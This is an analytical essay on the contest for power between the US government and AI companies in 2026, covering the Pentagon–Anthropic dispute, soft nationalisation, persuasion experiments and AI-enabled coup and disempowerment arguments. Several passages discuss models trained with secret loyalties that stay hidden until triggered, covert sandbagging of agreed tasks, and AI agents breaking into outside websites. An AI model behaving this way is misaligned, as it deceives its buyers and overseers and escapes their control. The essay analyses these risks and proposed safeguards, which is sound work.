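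The result is a partial ban. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. Lin's injunction stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order and leaves contractors free to use Claude for other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could affect every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

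Two days later, just after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider set of uses than the two in the court record.

### A check on the state or an unelected veto

Trump and Hegseth objected mainly to a company deciding how the military may fight. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes their case more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not Amodei, whose successor might have quite different scruples.

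Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Retired military officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The case for a supplier's refusal as a check on government is strongest where the law does not yet address what technology has made possible. If AI suddenly makes it easy to analyse everyone's movements and messages, a refusal can give Congress time to decide whether to allow it.

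One company's refusal is a weak check on the government, though. After the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. Some of its competitors reportedly complied, so Qwest protected at most its own customers. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from looking elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

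For the same reason, Anthropic did not have a veto. It would have come much closer if every frontier company had refused, or if the Pentagon had needed years to replace Claude. A company could also create a hidden veto by training a model to fail at tasks the company had agreed to perform. Thayer's objection would then be hard to answer, because the buyer would have had no chance to choose another supplier.

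The timing and openness of a refusal matter more than whether a company has moral objections. A company that states its limits before signing leaves elected officials free to decide, provided they have alternatives. But the company has little freedom to refuse if officials can then threaten its unrelated business. Congress could settle the two disputed uses by law, which would be more democratic than leaving them to Amodei or Hegseth. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

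### Export orders, cryptography and subpoenas

The government had quicker success with export controls. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Mythos and a publicly available version called Fable. Officials lifted the order after Anthropic assured them it had made immediate fixes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. The same month, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of its newest model at the administration's request. OpenAI's compliance may be better evidence of state power than the order itself, since the company needed only a request after seeing what an order could do to a competitor.

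The companies were less cooperative on cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in methods used to protect data and reported them to the government. According to The New York Times, the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that would let small, tightly defined teams continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

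Anthropic and OpenAI responded jointly on 5 December. They said they were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they announced no pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The NSA may therefore have gained some say over what the companies publish without getting the pause.

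In the late 1970s the NSA tried to limit academic research on cryptography, and it eventually settled for a similar compromise, in which researchers could voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. The agency now has fewer people to persuade, because only a few companies have the most capable models, but those companies can also coordinate their answer, as they did here.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel AI companies to hand over information. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Models from both companies had recently broken into outside websites. Axios reported that the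 commission also planned to seek testimony from top executives at both companies.

The subpoenas give officials information that the companies might not volunteer, and fighting them would be expensive. The investigation may still end without a case. The commission can also subpoena a supermarket chain, so this power is compatible with ordinary regulation. The subpoenas would be evidence of political control only if officials used them to obtain something unrelated to consumer protection.

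### Nationalisation and "soft nationalisation"

Full nationalisation means the government owns and runs a company. The United States took over its railways during the First World War and returned them in 1920. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a powerful technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He expected an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than an outright seizure.

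Officials in 2026 treated frontier models as matters of national security and threatened to compel a company to supply one, which strengthens part of that argument. But a full takeover still looks unlikely. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep production going during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners fairly. At its offering price, Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year.

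The government might not get much for its money, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, their researchers could resign, and foreign customers might not trust a model owned by the US government. A president who believed a rival country was about to gain a decisive military advantage might accept all these drawbacks, especially if Congress agreed.

"Soft nationalisation" would avoid most of the problems of outright nationalisation. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the term in a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, arguing that the government would probably gain control gradually, through many partial legal powers, without owning the companies. The government can use export rules to decide who may use a model, and security reviews to affect when it appears. It can use procurement law to penalise a supplier for the restrictions it sets, as the D.C. Circuit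 has now confirmed, and it may be able to use the Defense Production Act to force a sale. None of these powers alone gives officials control of a company, but together they could leave it with few important decisions to make.

Officials used or threatened most of these powers in 2026, which makes soft nationalisation much more plausible than full nationalisation. The main argument against it is that control through many partial powers requires somebody to decide what they are for, and officials have not coordinated their use. The Pentagon called Anthropic a threat while the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped shape the new system for reviewing models, and officials then told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testing centre to stop its similar work.

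### Shares in the companies

Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The idea came partly from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who raised it with Trump in 2025, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. By July OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, which a public investment fund could hold on behalf of citizens.

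Executives at Microsoft and Meta rebuffed the idea of government ownership. Anthropic had not discussed it, and has instead floated payments to Americans from taxes on AI companies. Some Republican senators were also sceptical, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than Trump. Trump said "I might" when TIME asked him in a later interview about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

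The government owns nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel but has no seat on its board. A similar stake in an AI company would give it little direct control. It would also give citizens less than headlines suggest. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has sought, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American.

The larger effect might be on regulation. If a strict safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7 billion. Officials would have a new reason to regulate the company less strictly, and perhaps to favour it over competitors in which the government owned no shares. A stake meant to give the government power over OpenAI could therefore increase the company's political influence. A tax, or a fund that held shares in the whole industry, would reduce favouritism between companies, but the government would still gain financially from the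 industry's growth.

### A third reading

Despite the conflict over Anthropic, the executive branch and its favoured companies could also be partners, strengthening each other at the expense of Congress, the courts and rival companies. The president would get investment, donations and useful technology without needing a new law, while the companies would get contracts, light regulation and help against the states.

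Several events fit this reading. Trump answered the September calls for regulation with the voluntary Accord, which needed no vote in Congress. OpenAI's president donated heavily to Trump's super PAC, and OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement just as the government was shutting out Anthropic. In his leaked memo, Amodei attributed Anthropic's treatment to its support for regulation and its failure to support Trump, though he had an obvious interest in that explanation. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also sits on a White House AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation.

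But favour has not reliably protected anyone. Ferguson's commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and the administration asked OpenAI to delay a launch. Anthropic, though supposedly out of favour, signed the Accord seven months after Trump's ban. The courts have also remained an obstacle to the administration, since agencies complied with Lin's injunction even though it blocked an order the president had personally given.

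The third reading therefore describes some individual deals better than it describes the whole relationship. It would be more convincing if regulators dropped cases against donors or if the government repeatedly gave contracts to political allies without competition. Congress could make either easier to detect by requiring the administration to publish its agreements with AI companies, including any promise of shares.

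### Who prevailed

The government was most successful when it could act at once under an existing law, and least successful when it tried to extend its punishment of Anthropic beyond its own purchases. The companies did best when they could delay, or continue what they were already doing, but they have repeatedly failed when they needed Congress to act. The table covers only conflicts that became public, so it omits cases where a company dropped a plan because it feared the White House, or an official dropped one because a company might object.

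| Conflict | What officials wanted | What the companies wanted | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | All lawful uses | Anthropic wanted two exceptions | Neither side: Anthropic kept its limits and lost Pentagon business |
| Ban across government and contractor boycott | No agency or military contractor to deal with Anthropic | Anthropic wanted to keep these customers | Anthropic, through the California court |
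| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | No Claude in defence systems or defence contracts | Anthropic wanted the designation removed | The government, unless the full appeals court intervenes |
| Review of models before release | 90 days' access, in a draft order | Less time, by one account | Mostly the companies: 30 days, and voluntary |
| Foreign access to Mythos and Fable | Access withdrawn on security grounds | Anthropic wanted to keep serving foreign users | The government, which restored access after fixes |
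| Launch of OpenAI's model in June | A delay | OpenAI had planned an earlier launch | The government |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Most senators rejected a moratorium, though the White House wanted one | Many companies wanted an override | The senators, so far |
| Calls for more oversight in September | Trump wanted no slowdown | Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted more government oversight | Trump, who offered a voluntary accord |
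| Government shares in AI companies | Trump was interested, but his advisers differed on the design | OpenAI was willing, Microsoft and Meta were not | No deal |
| Consumer protection investigation | Documents and testimony | No public position on the demands | Undecided |
| Cryptography research | A pause, or small teams working with the NSA | OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to continue | Undecided: the companies announced no pause but consult the government on disclosure |

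## Could more capable AI turn influence into lasting control?

In 2026, officials could refuse AI companies partly because they had other suppliers and partly because people still did most of the government's work. More capable AI might remove both conditions, and some researchers argue that the change could be irreversible. Their mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that lasting control by AI companies is likely. Of four arguments published in 2025 and 2026, only one, on coups, is mainly about a small group seizing power. The others concern states neglecting their citizens, people in general losing influence, and governments losing the ability to restrain AI. In some of those outcomes, the companies would lose power too.

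### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers, police, tax officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Most of the cooperation a ruler needs is more routine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even collecting taxes depends on most people complying voluntarily.

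Company leaders also depend on other people. OpenAI's employees, for example, objected to Greg Brockman's political donations, and he could more easily ignore them if AI could do their work. When a model replaces a soldier or an engineer who might have refused an order, that check is lost unless the model's developers have trained it to refuse in similar cases.

### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over a country. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

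1. Seizing power has required the cooperation of many people.
2. AI could become able to do those people's work, including military planning, hacking and eventually fighting.
3. A small group could control such AI while everyone else had nothing comparable.
4. The group could succeed before courts, legislators or the armed forces stopped it.

The argument depends on a group having exclusive control of the most capable AI, because the courts, the army and rival companies would be harder to defeat if they had equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a group could get this control. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys one person. A few people inside a company could keep a far more capable model to themselves. Or a company's leaders could train a secret loyalty into models that the government then buys.

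A secret loyalty is the most direct way for a company that sells AI to the government to gain control over the government. Even if a supplier cannot alter a model after installation, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case, it could have trained a loyalty into the model beforehand. There is no public evidence that any commercial model has one. A much cruder case of political tampering came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed at once because Grok mentioned the subject constantly. A secret loyalty would be harder to notice, because a competent conspirator would train the model to behave normally until the loyalty was needed.

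### States that no longer need their citizens

Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compares a country that lives off AI with one that lives off oil. Drago later developed the argument with Rudolf Laine:

1. States look after their citizens largely because the citizens' work pays for the state and keeps it strong.
2. AI will do most of that work, so states will get their revenue from AI and its owners.
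3. States that do not need their citizens' work tend to neglect them, as many oil-rich states have.
4. Citizens will have too little leverage left to prevent this.

The argument relies mostly on a comparison with oil states, whose record is mixed. Oil money has barely reached most people in Equatorial Guinea, while Norway has used it to support generous public services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, so a country's institutions may matter more than where its revenue comes from. But the comparison may also understate the risk, because even an oil dictatorship has to keep its soldiers and police loyal, and AI might eventually replace them as well.

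It is unclear whether five AI companies would gain power over a government that got most of its revenue from them. The government would be very reluctant to offend them, which would give them far more structural power than they have now. But it would also have a strong reason to take them over, as several oil states did with foreign oil companies in the 1970s.

### Losing influence gradually

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody needs to plan a takeover. They argue from six claims, which in shortened form are:

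1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both of these influences will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
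5. Trouble in one system can spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change policy.
6. If this goes far enough, people will lose the ability to direct resources or events, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends most on the idea that society serves people because it needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies therefore need people as both customers and workers. If wages collapsed, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want, and governments would have less reason to educate them. Firms and agencies would still replace people with AI to avoid falling behind competitors that did.

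Gradual disempowerment could leave the leaders of AI companies as powerless as everyone else. They would face the same pressure to delegate to AI, and might end up formally in charge of decisions they no longer understood. It is therefore a reason to worry about AI, but weak support for the claim that AI companies will control the government.

### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still stop the development of advanced AI if they later decided that they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI. The argument has four main premises:

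1. Governments may conclude that further AI development is too dangerous.
2. They could stop it by limiting large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips in data centres that inspectors can find.
3. This will stop working if chips spread too widely, training becomes too cheap, or somebody builds or releases a dangerous model first.
4. Several of these changes are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

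Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no known method can prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

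Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraining AI, and rates the influence of AI companies as "reversible" and society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse. The companies can be expected to lobby against restraint and may use their own models to win over the public. Their influence could make governments wait too long, but the permanent loss of the option to restrain AI would come from the spread of chips, methods and models.

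### What experiments show about AI persuasion

A company that could reliably change people's minds would not need a coup to gain lasting control. Researchers have tested AI's ability to persuade people more directly than any other part of the arguments about lasting control.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The most effective simple method was telling the model to present facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal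 information about the participant added less than one point. When told to present facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

These experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI persuasion will concentrate power. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, so companies with the best training methods may have an advantage. But the researchers also had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This method, which a modestly funded campaign could also use, raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer.

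*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments that compared AI with skilled people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

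| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters, so it might have less of an advantage in speech. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

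Most of the persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI had also raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

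Getting people to act may be more useful to a company than changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among existing supporters of the cause. A company trying to block a bill might only need to get sympathetic users to write to Congress, which would be much easier than converting its opponents.

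Changing a political outcome would be much harder than persuading the participants in these studies. They were British volunteers who were paid to take part, and in the contest with debaters their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Most people would ignore a campaign's invitation to do the same. As an invented example, suppose a company gets 10% of a state's million voters to have a long political conversation, and 2% of those still vote differently some months later. That changes 2,000 votes. If the company reached them on the eve of the election and 13% voted differently, it would change 13,000. Both estimates generously assume that each point of opinion change switches one voter in a hundred. Either number could decide a close race, but to gain lasting control a company would have to keep doing this while opponents used AI too and journalists investigated the last election.

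AI companies have an advantage that campaigns lack. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone could use the best models, the companies would decide which positions those models argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company would not have to persuade them to start. Barnett also cites a report that an AI company had apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. This single case is better evidence that a company was willing to try to sway opinion than that it succeeded.

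### Multiplying the steps

Several steps would have to happen for an AI company to gain lasting control, and the overall probability depends heavily on how likely one assumes each to be. The percentages in this table are invented. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have.

| Step | Sceptic | Middle | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of the work of officials, soldiers and researchers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
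| Government hands most of that work to AI | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| One company, or a few acting together, controls the AI it uses | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Courts, Congress, the military and voters fail to stop the company from overriding elected officials | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Nobody can reverse this later | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All five | 0.012% | 0.86% | 13% |

The middle figure is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00864. The worried reader's answer is more than a thousand times the sceptic's. Their differences over what AI will be able to do and how much work government will hand over account for only a factor of three. The remaining factor of 360 comes from their political disagreements over whether one company can shut out its rivals, whether institutions can stop it, and whether anyone can undo the result.

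Calculations like this can mislead in both directions. Splitting a scenario into more steps almost always lowers the estimated probability, because people seldom assign 100% to any step. The steps also affect each other. If a company with exclusive control of the government's AI could use it to hide its actions, the chance that institutions fail might be 60% rather than 30%, which would double the middle figure to 1.7%.

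Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to using one multiplication for every kind of AI catastrophe, because different routes involve different steps. Gradual disempowerment, for example, does not require one company to win. Without that step, the middle column comes to 4.3%, but the outcome would no longer be control by an AI company. The numerical example helps locate disagreements and is not a forecast.

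### Rivals and open models

Competition is the most concrete reason to doubt that one company could gain control. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. If a company used its position to threaten the government, every rival would have a motive to expose it and could use the opportunity to replace it.

Davidson and colleagues would reply that competition could fail at a critical moment. If AI began doing most of the research on better AI, a company a few months ahead might greatly extend its lead before outsiders understood what had happened. Competitors may also want the same thing. They already lobby together on some issues. But agreeing to overthrow a government is very different from agreeing to oppose a tax, because rivals would have to trust each other while committing a crime.

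Open models would make exclusive control harder still, because a court, newspaper or small country could run one and use it to check the output of a company's model. This would be only partial protection. Someone running a million copies of a model can do far more than someone running ten, and a few companies own most of the computers used to run AI.

But wide diffusion also worsens the problem Barnett describes, because governments cannot realistically recall a model's weights once a developer has released them. Someone who mainly fears a company taking over will therefore tend to favour open models, while someone who mainly fears AI that nobody can stop will tend to oppose releasing the most capable ones. A person can hold both fears, but no policy on open models fully addresses both.

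### Institutions that fight back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe harmful feedback loops, such as companies using their wealth to buy influence that makes them richer still. Jedlička argues that real societies also produce opposing feedback, because people notice what is happening, form movements and change the rules. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives.

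The Senate's rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws, and the state laws that followed, support Jedlička.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that governments, markets and culture can check each other but can also corrupt each other, and that fixing a problem in one may create a weakness in another. For example, if AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would be better off, but they would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

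Today's opponents of the AI industry have jobs, votes and money, and both companies and governments need them. Their success is good evidence that people may act while they still have leverage, but it is little evidence about whether they could regain that leverage after losing it. Jedlička's argument also gives reason to think the future is less predictable, but not that it is safe, since a backlash can fail or bring a worse government to power.

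### Concentration is not permanence

Concentrated power often does not last. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining around 1880, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. Anyone who argues that an AI company could gain lasting control has to explain why nothing similar could happen to it.

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the ability to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment would be permanent only if all three failed, and evidence that one has failed is not evidence about the others.

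The best reply is that AI could help a company or ruler prevent its own removal. Standard Oil had no army and could not monitor every judge and prosecutor. A group whose AI ran the police, the courts' computer systems and the main sources of news might be able to block remedies like the court-ordered breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. This argument is coherent, but it assumes the group already has extraordinary power, so it explains how control could last better than how a company would gain it.

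### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want power to keep depending on many people's consent. AI developers and governments could train models to refuse to help with a coup, even on the orders of a chief executive or president. Independent inspectors could check models for secret loyalties before governments use them in sensitive work. Companies could also give several outside institutions access to their most capable models, and keep records that would reveal secret use by a small group. Military AI would need to obey the law rather than one commander.

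Kulveit and colleagues put more emphasis on measurement. To detect gradual disempowerment, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also want limits on AI's influence, stronger ways for people to steer institutions, and research on keeping whole societies aligned with human interests. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Drago and Laine favour AI that makes individual workers more productive over AI that replaces them, so that people keep their economic leverage.

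Barnett's proposals would preserve the government's power to act:

- locate existing AI chips, and build location checks into new ones;
- keep chip manufacturing in a small number of places;
- develop ways to verify what chips are doing without exposing everything on them;
- require companies to report their models' abilities and safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers;
- begin talks with China on how each country could verify the other's restraint.

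Some of these safeguards conflict with each other. Barnett would discourage sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power through the cloud instead, because inspectors can watch a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. That would also increase dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government that followed this advice would need rules to stop the cloud companies from abusing their position, such as a duty to serve customers on equal terms.

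### What the companies say about themselves

AI companies have openly acknowledged this risk. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In 2017, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Elon Musk in an email that his proposed terms could give him absolute control over a future general AI. They reminded him that he had helped found OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship. The email became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against the company.

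Dario Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranking AI companies among the actors that might use powerful AI to seize power, after the Chinese government, democracies with advanced AI and other autocracies with large data centres. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He wrote that the companies' governance deserves close scrutiny because they have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users.

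Such statements are easy to make, and the founders' voting power at Anthropic and several other companies runs counter to them. The companies also disagree about which abilities to watch. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that its main safety framework tracks and said it would address the problem through other rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

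Anthropic has tried to build a safeguard into its model, Claude. In Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot yet verify how reliably Claude would refuse, and Anthropic can rewrite the document or train a different model without it. A model that refuses unlawful orders could check a president as well as its maker, but after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a company that trains its model this way could lose its Pentagon business.

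## How is the companies' power argued as a political issue for 2028 and beyond?

Politicians on the left and the right accuse AI companies of having too much power, though they mostly mean the power the companies have now rather than the lasting control that some researchers fear. They disagree about who should have that power instead. Large majorities of Americans agree with the complaint when pollsters ask about it, but hardly any say AI is the issue that decides their vote. AI will very probably be prominent in the 2028 presidential campaign, but the companies' power may be only a small part of the debate about AI.

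### Four versions of the complaint

Some critics object to a few very rich people owning AI, even if the technology is safe. Ownership is the main objection of Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In a Senate speech in December 2025, reported by Common Dreams, he named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel among the men shaping humanity's future "without any democratic input or oversight". His ally Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the midterms that the new House majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", according to Miller and colleagues. Senator Elizabeth Warren adds a financial complaint, warning that Anthropic's share offering would leave Americans "holding the bag if the AI bubble bursts" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

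Populist conservatives share part of this view. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the Associated Press that Congress must protect workers, children online and people "threatened by data centers". He emphasizes the companies' effects on families and towns more than their owners' wealth. He also opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, expressed views close to Sanders's at a Washington conference in September.

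Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, is concerned that private companies are making dangerous decisions without enough public oversight. He said in September that industry leaders "should not exclusively guide the regulatory process", according to WPSU's *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development* (2026). He noted that those leaders openly discuss losing the ability to guide their own technology. Shapiro says he is "not a doomer" and rejects an indefinite halt. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction, NDTV Profit reports.

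Libertarians and some conservatives fear that safety rules will increase the largest companies' power. Malone News (2026), a partisan newsletter, compares such rules with the federal meat inspection law of 1906. Chicago's big meatpackers had supported inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. They persuaded Congress to keep paying for the inspectors, while the law extended compliance costs to their smaller competitors. Vice President JD Vance expressed a similar suspicion when AI executives asked for oversight in September, saying it felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

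The newsletter's argument does not fit the bill it attacks most, Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence. It treats the timing as suspicious because the bill came five days before an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew attention to the issue. Yet it also says that the sponsors cited OpenAI's July break-in, which happened well before the bill. And a law that stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from doing their most ambitious work seems unlikely to benefit them. The comparison with meatpacking works better against certification schemes.

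### Who should have the power instead

All four groups think the heads of a few companies have too much say over AI policy, but their remedies would give that say to different people.

| Complaint | Who makes it | Who should have more say | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires rule | Sanders, Casar, Warren | Congress and a strong federal agency | A ban on superintelligence, stricter laws, no bailouts |
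| Companies harm families and towns | Hawley, Bannon | Workers, parents and local communities | Investigations, child protection, federal tracking of AI risks |
| Nobody oversees a dangerous technology | Shapiro, Ossoff | National and international regulators | Safety standards, and slower development if necessary |
| Safety rules protect the biggest companies | Vance, libertarians | Smaller companies and their customers | Few rules and more competition |

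These groups can therefore block a policy together more easily than they can pass one. When the Senate voted 99-1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, senators only had to agree that they disliked the proposal. A new federal department would immediately divide the groups, since Vance thinks heavy regulation would help both China and the largest companies. Libertarians would not support every restriction that reduces the industry's power. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) accepts that towns may turn data centres away but opposes a national ban on building them.

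Democrats also disagree about the companies' power. After the midterms, Governor Gavin Newsom of California said he would welcome back technology executives who stopped supporting Trump. He said Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman "deserve a seat at the table" when government writes AI rules, and suggested that AI executives could join his administration if he became president, according to Common Dreams' *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’ Critics Respond* (2026). Newsom also wants tougher liability laws. He blames public anger mostly on Trump's dealings with the companies, while Sanders blames the companies' power. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for strong AI rules, predicted that Newsom's approach would sink his campaign. A Democratic primary between candidates with these views could produce a more direct argument about company power than the general election.

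### How the companies and the administration reply

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argues that wide access is the answer to concentrated power. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) calls AI a tool that everyone should be able to use, and wants a path between development "without speed limits" and control by "a self-appointed elite". A small business with an excellent AI model can do work that once required a large company's staff, so selling AI widely could spread power even if few companies make it. This is a serious reply to Sanders, but customers with access still do not control how OpenAI trains its models, which requests the models refuse or who gets the newest one first. OpenAI also earns more when more people use its products.

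The companies can also point out that they have asked for regulation. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff and possible 2028 candidate, told the Associated Press that he had never before seen an industry or chief executive do so. But Warren doubts that executives will accept meaningful rules on their own businesses, and the companies' record on particular bills partly supports her.

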